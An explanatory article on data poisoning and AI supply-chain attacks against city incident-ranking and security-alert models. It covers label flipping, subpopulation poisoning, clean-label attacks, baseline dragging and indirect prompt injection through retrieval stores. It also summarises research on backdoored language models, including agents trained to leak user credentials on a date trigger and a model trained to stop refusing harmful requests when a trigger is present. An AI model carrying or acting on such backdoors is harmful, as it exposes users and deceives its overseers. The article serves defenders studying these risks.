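# Data poisoning and AI supply-chain compromise in smart-city and security-operations systems

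## How city and security-operations models are built, and from whose parts

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering, relabelling or withholding training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. It is one way to attack an AI supply chain, which consists of the data, labels, base models, software, hardware and services that go into a system, and the organisations that supply them. Few cities or network-security teams build a model alone. A city may buy its road sensors from one firm and its predictive software from another. A security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them, depends on outside reports about malware it has not yet encountered, and some organisations also hire an outside company to monitor their networks. Someone who tampers with one of those parts can change a model's output without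 breaking into the organisation that uses it.

### Training, testing and reuse

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, called labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Labels come from people or software, such as a traffic officer who codes a crash as serious, an analyst who marks an alert as a false alarm, or an antivirus program that flags a file. A ranking model usually scores each item and sorts by score, so it can do harm without making an outright mistake, for example by moving an alert from fifth place to five-hundredth while keeping it on the list.

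Before a model goes into use, its developers test it on labelled examples that they kept out of training, called the test set. The share it gets right is its accuracy. Security teams also count false positives (alarms over nothing) and false negatives (attacks it missed). *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, advises dividing data into training, development and evaluation sets with no overlap. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that a fault runs through the whole collection. If one contractor supplied both the training and test records, the model will score well for reproducing the contractor's errors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in supply-chain guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, warns that a comparison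 against reference data is invalid if the reference data is poisoned too.

Models also go out of date when the data they receive changes, for example when an upstream supplier switches a measurement from miles to kilometres, two companies merge and their staff start opening unfamiliar files, or a new type of malware appears. Engineers call the resulting gap between training data and current data "drift", and they usually correct it by retraining the model periodically on recent records. NSA and its partners want developers to verify and validate the model again each time new data or user feedback goes in. Each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from industrial plants (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Operators there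 retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with slow changes in its signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to treat them as normal, so that it misses a real attack later.

Many developers take a base model that another party has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. One reason is that training a model from scratch is expensive. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, far more than a traffic-software vendor could gather and check. Developers who fine-tune a base model depend on the party that trained it, because a fault in the base model can survive fine-tuning.

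A language model can also draw on a retrieval store, a collection of documents that it searches and reads when it answers. Changing the store changes the answers without retraining. This lets a team add new threat reports every morning, but it also lets anyone who can insert a false report influence the answers.

### Two systems and their suppliers

The first of two invented systems ranks a city's road and safety incidents by district so that dispatchers and repair crews know where to go first. A contractor's cameras and traffic counters send readings to a data platform that several city departments share. Staff use the platform to close each incident record with a code for what happened and how serious it was. A vendor periodically retrains its model using those codes as labels. This layout is fairly ordinary. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues,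 2020) describes sensors around a city that send data to a central server, or to small computers near the sensors, for uses that include estimating congestion and detecting accidents.

A managed security provider, a company that does SOC work for other organisations, runs the other system. Its clients use intrusion detection systems (IDS), which classify network traffic or system events as normal or hostile and raise more alerts than anyone can read. One model ranks the alerts for all the clients, and the provider's analysts start from the top. The provider trains the model on the clients' logs, outside threat reports and the analysts' verdicts. This creates a loop, because an alert that the model ranks low may never get a verdict, and then nothing in the next round of training corrects the ranking. The analysts also use a language-model assistant that looks up information in a retrieval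 store.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists six components that a vendor may have to source: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Labels are worth listing separately from training data because they often come from different people.

| Part | City ranking | Alert ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Sensor contractor | Clients (logs), publishers of threat reports |
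| Labels | City staff who close incident records | The provider's analysts, outside services that classify files |
| Base model | Outside developer, chosen by the vendor | Outside developer, chosen by the provider |
| Fine-tuning and retraining | Model vendor | Security provider |
| Software | Vendor, authors of the code libraries it uses | Provider, authors of the code libraries it uses |
| Hardware and hosting | Sensor contractor, operator of the data platform | Clients, a cloud company |
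| Retrieval store | None | Provider's case notes, publishers of threat reports |

Nobody in either chain sees all of it. The contractor knows which camera was broken in March but can't see the ranking. The vendor sees the records the platform exports and would have trouble telling a quiet district from one with a dead camera. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that city systems have a further weakness that makes an attack likely, because they gather large amounts of data from devices such as smartphones and rely heavily on public data. This is a prediction based on how such systems work, and the survey cites no city incident to support it.

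### Poisoning and what resembles it

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, and what the attacker controls and knows. The stage is the most useful of these for telling poisoning apart from other problems. Each class of attack has an identifier, and the Australian guidance uses these identifiers to map its own list of risks. In June 2025 NIST added a notice to the publication record for Vassilev and colleagues about an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins, so the identifiers are worth checking before anyone copies them into a contract.

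Poisoning happens in or before training. If an employee of the sensor contractor deletes a month of collision records from one district, that is data poisoning. If someone edits the parameters in the file that the vendor ships, that is model poisoning, which means deliberately altering a model's parameters or updates directly rather than through its training data. Vassilev and colleagues find model poisoning mostly in supply-chain attacks and in federated learning, where each participant keeps its data and sends only model updates to be combined.

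In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input to make an uncompromised model misclassify it. Researchers have done this by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. In a study described in the NIST taxonomy, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Evasion doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model handles later inputs as it did before, whereas a poisoned model stays compromised until somebody repairs or replaces it.

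When operators train models on whatever data they receive, there is little separation between inputs and training data. In an incident on VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files and the verdicts on them, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family. The files arrived as inputs but soon became training data, and the service came to misclassify the family.

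Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a sentence inside a retrieved document can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Prompt injection is indirect when a third party plants the text in something the model will read, such as a threat report in the security provider's retrieval store. A planted document that contains only false facts, with no command, is harder to classify. The NIST taxonomy also counts it as indirect prompt injection, and cites work in which a single document was enough to steer a model's answers. It is not data poisoning in the strict sense because no training takes place, but a defender would still ask who put the document there, as they would with a training record.

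Data can also be bad without an attack, because of duplicate records, missing descriptions or too few sensors in a district. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives low-quality and biased data no NIST class because the flaws are unintentional. But intent is hard to infer from a dataset. A collision wrongly coded as minor looks the same whether the clerk was tired or bribed. Random errors tend to cancel out over many records, while an attacker's changes all skew the data in one direction. Accidental errors can do this too, as when a camera always fails in the rain. NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual change is probably drift and abrupt, dramatic change is probably an attack. This rule works for attackers who move quickly, but it would work poorly for someone with a year's access to a data feed, who can alter a few records at a time and stay within normal variation.

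### What the attacker is after

The top-level attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy are loss of availability, integrity and privacy, plus misuse for generative systems. The taxonomy also describes three aims of poisoning that recur throughout the research.

General degradation, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything until its owner stops using it. In an early case from 2008, Nelson and colleagues generated spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the retrained spam filter then blocked more legitimate mail. Another simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples wrong labels, though the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of them to ruin a whole model. This damage usually shows up in the standard performance figures.

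A targeted attack changes the output for a small number of chosen cases. A variant called subpopulation poisoning affects every case that matches some set of features, such as those from one district or one client's network. The number of poisoned samples it needs is proportional to the size of that group. Ramirez and colleagues measure an attack's success mainly by how far accuracy falls. This suits attacks meant to degrade a model generally, but largely misses the aim of targeted attacks, where the attacker may prefer that accuracy not fall at all. Targeted attacks can produce silent bias, a systematic error confined to some group, place or condition and too small to move the overall metrics.

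A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues published the first such attack in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice, after which the classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. Controlling later inputs is difficult for the city ranking, because somebody has to get the trigger in front of a camera, but much easier for the alert ranking, because an intruder generates his own network traffic.

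### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see results, and grey-box for anything in between. White-box studies show the worst case. Suppliers and customers mostly have grey-box knowledge. The sensor contractor knows its own records exactly, and a client of the security provider can see how its own alerts rank. An attacker can partly make up for not knowing the rest by training a substitute model, working out poisoned samples against it and submitting them to the real one.

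The weakest attacker controls only one sensor or user account, and so can influence some training examples but usually not their labels, a restriction the literature calls clean-label. Such an attacker can still do damage. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sent ordinary-looking mail from a blacklisted address, the filter's own rules labelled it spam, and the mislabelled mail went into the next round of training. Threat-intelligence platforms that accept files from anyone have the same problem, because outside antivirus signatures supply the labels.

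An attacker who takes over an analyst's account, or a clerk's on the city platform, also gains control over labels. One who controls a whole supplier may control a very large share of the data. Ramirez and colleagues report that experiments usually poison at most just under 30% of all samples, while Madani and Vlajic, whose work the NIST taxonomy cites, designed an IDS on the assumption that less than 2% of instances are poisoned. The 2% figure might be reasonable for a few hijacked accounts, but even 30% is too low for a city with one sensor contractor.

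Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal incident. In all three, outside attackers influenced training because the system kept updating itself on what the public sent it. The alert ranking also updates itself this way. The city ranking does so only in part, so an attacker would more likely need a position inside a supplier.

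An attacker is strongest inside the training pipeline, where they can change the code, the parameters or the data. One published supply-chain attack, Dropout Attack, leaves the training data alone and manipulates the random choices that training software makes, which can lower a model's performance on selected classes only. Such manipulation is hard to check for because honest training also involves randomness. Vassilev and colleagues list models that withstand supply-chain poisoning as a critical open problem.

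## What silent bias is and why overall accuracy hides it

A city will probably judge its incident ranking by a single figure, such as the share of real incidents the model misses across all districts. That figure is an average, so it can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse in one district.

### A working definition

A model has a silent bias against a group when its error rate for that group is too high, the excess recurs in new cases, and the effect on the overall metrics is too small for the owner's routine tests to detect. "Too high" means above the rate the buyer agreed to or, if nobody agreed on one, above the rate the model would have had with complete and correctly labelled training data. The excess must recur so that bad luck, such as four misses in one stormy week, doesn't count. Whether a bias is silent also depends on the tests, so a city that labels 200 incidents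 a year will overlook a bias that a city with 200 labelled incidents per district would catch.

The definition leaves the cause open. Poisoning, drift and honest mistakes in a dataset can all produce a silent bias.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that their attack on a chosen group, unlike a backdoor, causes errors on unaltered data. So enough ordinary incidents from the affected district will expose a silent bias, but they will expose a backdoor only if the trigger appears by chance.

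Drift happens after training, so one way to tell it from poisoning is to test the model on incidents from the training period. A drifted model should still do well on them, while a poisoned one will already do badly in the affected district. The test only works with labels that the suspected supplier didn't provide.

The same test can't distinguish poisoning from unintended dataset bias, which is also present from the start. Buolamwini and Gebru found systematic accuracy gaps between demographic groups in commercial gender classifiers, with no attacker involved. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit demographic bias in a finished model without access to its training data or parameters.

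### How a doubled miss rate disappears

The overall error rate is the sum of each group's share of the cases multiplied by its error rate:

E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + s₅₀e₅₀

Suppose a city has 50 districts and the ranking misses 10% of true incidents in each, meaning it places them too low for anyone to respond. One district has 2% of the city's true incidents. If its miss rate doubles to 20%, the city-wide miss rate rises from 10.0% to 10.2% (0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 20%). Overall accuracy changes even less because it also counts the records that needed no response. If 1% of records are true incidents and the false alarms stay the same, accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points.

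If retraining also lowered the miss rate by about 0.2 points in each of the other 49 districts, the vendor would report the same city-wide miss rate as before.

How many labelled incidents would it take to notice? For a test of whether a miss rate has moved from p₀ to p₁, the usual normal approximation gives

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of catching a real change. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.20, n is about 86 incidents from the affected district. In a sample that size, the expected number of misses rises from about 9 to about 17.

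That assumes the city already suspects the right district. If it tests all 50 districts at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms even when nothing is wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by 50, which raises z₁ to 3.29 and the required sample to about 176.

| What the city tests | Labelled incidents from the district | Labelled incidents if sampled city-wide |
|---|---|---|
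| One district it already suspects | 86 | 4,300 |
| All 50 districts | 176 | 8,800 |
| Only the overall rate (10.0% to 10.2%) | n/a | about 178,000 |

A city that labels 500 true incidents a month gets about ten from this district, so it would need nearly nine months to collect 86 and about a year and a half to collect 176. The vendor may well retrain the model in the meantime. These numbers are also optimistic because they are calculated as if incidents were independent, though one storm can cause dozens, and as if the old 10% rate were known exactly. If the city must also estimate the old rate from a sample, it needs about 199 incidents from each period.

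An attacker may also choose a group that nobody reports on, such as wet nights in one district. Splitting each district by day and night and by wet and dry gives 200 groups, averaging 0.5% of incidents each. The city would then need about 41,000 labelled incidents to catch the same doubling in a group of that size. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) warns that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small, well-placed distortions. The number of incidents needed here supports that warning, at least for audits that draw their cases at random.

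### Poisoning aimed at one group

Jagielski and colleagues were the first to define this attack formally. They measure its success by target damage, which is the rise in error within the chosen group, and collateral damage, which is the rise in error everywhere else. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage. The attack becomes an ordinary targeted attack if the group is a single case, and general degradation if the group is everyone.

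Their attacker can't see the training data or the model's parameters and can only add examples to the training set. He has a separate dataset of the same kind, and in most of the experiments he also knows the model's architecture. He picks a group either by its recorded attributes, such as race and education, or by having software sort the data into 100 clusters of similar examples. He then copies examples from that group, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set. The researchers measured the damage on new examples from the same group.

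The experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, used 25,000 training images. When the attacker added as many poisoned images as the cluster had clean ones, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points, with about 180 images added to each. On a dataset of faces, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by 38.5 points, with about 38 images added to each. In census data used to predict income, the attacker added two poisoned records for every clean one, and accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

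These figures describe an attacker's best targets, since the researchers attacked many groups and reported results for the one, five or ten hit hardest. The attack did less damage in other tests. When the researchers retrained only part of a language model, accuracy on the worst-hit cluster of film reviews fell by about 5 points with equal numbers of clean and poisoned reviews. On CIFAR-10, the damage dropped to around 16 points when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture.

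The attacks weren't perfectly silent either, because they also lowered accuracy on images outside the target. For the large CIFAR-10 model, this collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. A loss of 61.6 points on a cluster with about 1% of the images lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, so most of the total drop of roughly 1.9 points came from images outside the target. An owner might notice the drop by comparing the model with a clean copy, but a buyer who has only seen the poisoned version can't make that comparison.

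Jagielski and colleagues also prove that if a model makes a separate decision for each of k groups in n training records, an attacker who adds at most n/k records can change the decision for some group more often than not. Intuitively, the smallest group has at most n/k records, and the attacker only has to outvote those. With 50 groups, n/k is 2% of the data. Real models don't treat groups quite so separately (no group fell to zero accuracy even at the highest level of poisoning), and the proof covers only automatic defences, with no people checking carefully labelled data.

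In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and celebrity photographs, and found that the smallest groups were not the most vulnerable. They flipped labels already in the data instead of adding records, and they defined groups by annotations such as religion or hair colour. Average damage to the smallest groups was only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs. The models didn't seem to learn them as groups. For mid-sized groups, the damage depended heavily on the size of the model. On one group of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82.

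Damage also varied by dataset. For groups with about 3% of the training data, it reached 80 points in the census records but only about 25 in the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the census records list each person's group, while a model has to infer hair colour or age from pixels. If they are right, the city ranking is a fairly easy target, because the district is a column in its data. Their heaviest attack on the census data flipped two-thirds of the target group's labels. For a district with 2% of the records, flipping the same share would be 1.3% of the whole dataset, below even the 2% that Madani and Vlajic allowed for.

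*(A)iSpy* (2026) describes compromised training software that recognises examples from the target group as it processes them and overwrites their labels, so the false labels need not appear in any stored file.

### Poisoning fairness

Some attacks are designed to widen the gap between groups. The one in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) adds records that push a model towards predicting the outcome from a person's gender alone. On datasets about credit, drug use and reoffending, it widened the gaps between men and women far more than earlier attacks had. At the largest dose, with as many poisoned records as clean ones, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. This weakens the paper's claim that the attack preserves overall performance, at least at that dose.

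Each gender makes up about half of the drug-use dataset, and a model that used only gender would be right about 59% of the time. By the group-error formula, a large error in a large group noticeably lowers overall accuracy, so a bias stays silent only if the group is small, the error is small, or an improvement elsewhere offsets it.

Attackers may have more options in federated learning, because they can alter the model's parameters directly. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes one attack that maintains overall accuracy by hiding bias in parameters the model hardly uses. Another attack it describes increased the disparity between groups by 90% at its strongest setting.

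With language models, the "group" can be a kind of task. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports attacks that changed how models of 2 to 32 billion parameters behaved on chosen tasks. The changed behaviour appeared in other tasks only 0.47% of the time on average, so a standard benchmark that leaves out the chosen task would show almost no sign of the attack.

The training text can also look harmless. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, prompted a model to assume a stereotype, had it write stories and computer code, and filtered out anything that mentioned the stereotyped group. They then fine-tuned other models on what was left. On a test of social stereotypes, the bias score rose by an average of 14.2 points, while general ability stayed largely intact. This average compares each model at its worst point during training with the original model before fine-tuning,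 so it probably overstates the increase a typical buyer would get.

### Poisoning the link between two facts

A careful buyer might compare totals before and after a delivery, such as the number of records per district and the number of serious collisions. An attacker can keep both the same by recoding a serious collision in the target district as minor and a minor one in another district as serious. The data then understates how many serious collisions happened in the target district.

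Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) worked out the general form of this trick in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. Suppose that, for two yes-or-no features, a share a of records has neither, b has only the second, c has only the first, and d has both. The attacker changes these shares to a + ε, b − ε, c − ε and d + ε. Each feature is as common as before, but the two occur together more often if ε is positive and less often if it is negative. To catch this, a defender has to check pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

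The researchers tested the attack on two image generators, training ten clean and ten poisoned copies for each configuration. In one test, they made high cheekbones and being male occur together more often in a set of celebrity photographs. The correlation between the two in the generated images, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.135 to 0.440 in one generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 in the other. Image quality hardly changed.

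Mohus and colleagues replaced 58% of the training photographs in that test, but in a separate experiment with another pair of features, the effect became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. Their evidence that each feature stayed equally common is weaker than it looks. In one comparison, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from about 6% to 51% between training runs, so comparing ten copies with ten others could easily miss a real shift. They expect the method to work on classifiers too, which would include rankings like the city's, but haven't tested this.

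### Errors that nobody records

The sample sizes above count true incidents with known outcomes, including those the model missed. A security provider's own records lack most of the missed incidents because low-ranked alerts rarely get a verdict. The records can therefore reveal harmless alerts that the model ranked too high, but rarely attacks that it ranked too low. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

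Suppose 100 real attacks raise an alert in one quarter, and the model ranks 90 of them high enough for analysts to read. They confirm all 90. In a later quarter, after poisoning, the model ranks only 80 out of 100 high enough, and the analysts confirm those 80. The miss rate calculated from their verdicts is zero in both quarters. The only trace of the poisoning is ten fewer confirmed attacks, which a manager could easily mistake for a drop in attacks.

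Analysts who read a random sample of the low-ranked alerts may find no attacks, because attacks are rare there. If 100,000 unread alerts include 20 missed attacks, about four out of five random samples of 1,000 alerts will contain none of the attacks.

The city is somewhat better off, because a serious collision that the ranking missed will often appear later in an ambulance log or insurance claim. Minor hazards leave fewer records. Police data has a similar gap because officers mostly record crime where they patrol.

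### Hard cases

Suppose the sensor contractor withholds half of one district's serious collision records and changes nothing else. If the district had 100 serious collisions in 1,000 records, the vendor now receives 50 in 950, and the apparent rate falls from 10% to about 5%. Every record the vendor receives is true, so checking them one by one finds nothing. If the contractor did this to change what the model learns, it is data poisoning, and if the model then ranks the district too low, the result is a silent bias. The formal attacks above don't cover this case, because one adds records and the other flips labels. If the contractor withheld the same records to comply with a privacy law, the bias would be the same, but it wouldn't be poisoning.

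A negligent supplier can do the same damage as a hostile one. If the contractor lost those 50 records in a botched software update, the model would learn the same bias and the district would wait just as long for a repair crew. That wouldn't be poisoning, which has to be deliberate. The city may never find out which kind of supplier it had, but it can still measure and correct the bias. Intent matters more after the correction, because a hostile supplier will adapt to it. A contractor who knows about the lost records and keeps quiet to avoid a penalty is a borderline case. He is withholding data deliberately, but not to change the model, so strictly speaking he isn't poisoning it.

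The buyer might also have accepted the bias. A city could decide to tolerate a 20% miss rate in an industrial district at night so that crews reach housing estates sooner. If it recorded that decision, the ranking has no silent bias, even though the districts get unequal service. But if the vendor's data produced the same 20% and nobody at the city knew, the bias is silent, even if officials would have agreed to it. They can still accept it once they find out, though people who work night shifts in that district may disagree.

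## How poisoned training data changes a model

An attacker who can only add or alter training records has to predict what the training program will do with them and choose them accordingly.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Call the clean data D, the attacker's records P and the model's parameters θ.

Victim: θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

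Attacker: choose P to maximise A(θ*(P))

L is the training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The victim minimises it over all the records, not knowing that some are poisoned. A is the attacker's score for the finished model, which depends on his aim. To degrade the model generally, he would score its error on clean data. To bias it against one district, he could score the damage there minus a penalty for collateral damage. He can usually use only a limited number of poisoned records, such as one per hundred clean ones.

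*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) analyzes poisoning of a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. The attacker fixes the labels of the poisoned records in advance and adjusts only their features to raise the loss on the clean training data. The victim's training loss also includes a penalty for large weights, which the attacker's objective omits because it is part of the training method and doesn't measure the harm.

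The attacker's records are hard to optimize because they affect his score only through training. Suppose he injects 1,000 records with 20 features each, and training takes an hour. Changing each of the 20,000 numbers slightly and retraining each time would take more than two years and tell him only which way to make his first adjustment. He is also unlikely to find a fast general method. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that two-level problems are NP-hard (no known method solves every case in a reasonable time) even when the outer level is linear and the inner one quadratic. With neural networks, the victim's half of the problem is usually intractable by itself, according to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022).

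Attackers therefore use approximations. For some classical models, they can replace the inner problem with the equations that hold at its minimum, which leaves a single-level problem. For neural networks, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes influence functions, which estimate how the trained parameters would shift if one record changed slightly. Another method, back-gradient descent, runs only a few training steps and works backwards through them to calculate each record's contribution. A third method, which needs less computation, adjusts the poisoned images until a training step on them also moves the parameters towards the attacker's goal. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, this method achieved the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large standard photograph collection.

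These methods find harmful records, but not necessarily the most harmful ones, so a model that withstands a published attack might still be vulnerable to a better one.

### Flipped labels, added records and triggers

Many attackers would flip labels without calculating which flips do the most damage, either at random to lower overall accuracy or within one class to make the model misclassify mainly that class. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack by Paudice and colleagues that searches for the flips that raise the loss most. It multiplied the error by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast-cancer records. These are worst-case figures from a white-box attack. A clerk who recodes collisions knows much less about the model, but can pick a junction for it to ignore and change that junction's records without an algorithm.

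An attacker who can't change existing records may be able to inject new ones. How much one record matters depends on the model. A support vector machine sets the boundary between two classes using only the examples nearest to it, so a single well-placed record can move the boundary a long way. In another case from the Ramirez survey, Biggio and colleagues used one record to raise the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. Clustering software groups similar items, such as malware samples, and a few records in the gap between two clusters can make it merge them.

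Clean-label attackers can change only the features. For example, an intruder who plans to steal files with a common backup tool might first use it for weeks to make ordinary backups. Analysts correctly mark the resulting alerts as harmless, so a check of the labels would find no mistakes, but the model learns to give alerts about that tool a low rank.

Clean-label attacks tend to need more records, probably because the ordinary features of each record already explain its label, so the model can predict the label without learning the attacker's feature. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two clean-label backdoor attacks worked only 48% and 2% of the time when they altered a tenth of the target class. The researchers had to let the attacks alter half of the class to make them effective enough to test their defence.

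A model learns a backdoor partly from the contrast between poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, and clean ones, which don't. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples alone may fail to learn the backdoor, but can learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. Diluting suspect data with clean data may therefore make the problem worse, and a team that inspects records one at a time may underestimate their combined effect.

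In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands. They trained agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Of the 36 backdoored agents trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore depends on the victim's clean data.

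### Dragging a baseline

Some detectors use no labels and flag whatever is far from a baseline of normal activity. Like the industrial detectors described earlier, they keep learning from the data they accept, so an attacker can shift the baseline a little at a time.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can do this to one of the simplest detectors. The detector averages n data points to get a centre and accepts any new point within a fixed distance of it, the radius. The average is easy to calculate, so the best attack has an exact solution, which is rare. The attacker submits a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack he wants to hide. The detector accepts the point and includes it in the average, which moves the centre and the edge slightly in that direction. He can then place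 the next point a little further out.

Suppose n is 1,000 and each new point replaces an average one, so the detector always holds 1,000 points. Each poisoned point moves the centre by a thousandth of a radius. After i points the centre has moved i/n radii, so moving it two radii takes 2,000 points, none of which raises an alarm.

If the detector keeps every point, each new one moves the centre less than the one before. The first moves it by about 1/1,000 of a radius, and the thousandth by about 1/2,000. The total displacement after i points is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving the centre by 2 radii takes at least 1,000 × (e² − 1), or about 6,400, points.

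| Distance the centre must move | Points needed if each displaces an average one | Points needed if the detector keeps all | Share of traffic needed if honest points arrive too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 | 50% |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,400 | 67% |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,100 | 75% |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,400 | 83% |

A detector with a long memory also adapts slowly to legitimate change. Suppose a client moves to a new cloud service and its normal traffic shifts permanently, though not so far that the detector rejects it. A detector with the fixed weight of 1,000 points gets halfway to the new normal after about 700 new points. One that has kept a million points needs another million, and in the meantime it compares the client's traffic with an outdated baseline. A larger fixed n is a compromise, but it slows the attacker and the legitimate adjustment by the same factor.

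Choosing more carefully which points to discard doesn't help much. Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule under which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, which should preserve variety in the data. On recorded web traffic, the centre still moved at a steady rate, about half as fast as when each new point replaced an average one.

The point counts in the table assume that the attacker sends all the data. Honest points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If an attacker sends a share ν of the points to a detector of the first kind, the centre's average displacement levels off at ν/(1 − ν) radii. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre about a twentieth of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it two radii takes two-thirds of the traffic, as the last column shows.

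This limit depends on the detector still accepting honest points after the centre has moved. A real detector would start to reject some of them, which weakens their pull on the centre and causes false alarms. Kloft and Laskov show that the limit remains nearly as strict if the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version whenever false alarms exceed a low threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the attacker with 5% of the traffic can still move the centre by at most about 0.06 radii on average. That should reassure a client whose intruder controls one laptop, but not a city with a single sensor contractor, because an attacker who compromised the contractor could control far more than 5% of the data.

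### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker could poison in a large language model's training set as a percentage of the total, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, which makes large models look hard to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need that much.

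The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

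Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, a score of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

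The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At the standard ratio of training tokens to parameters, that was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was no better protected, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

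Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through, and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their percentage. The examples were less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

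Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way. However, every dataset also contained as many normal refusals as poisoned examples. The added clean data was unrelated to harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in refusals would do.

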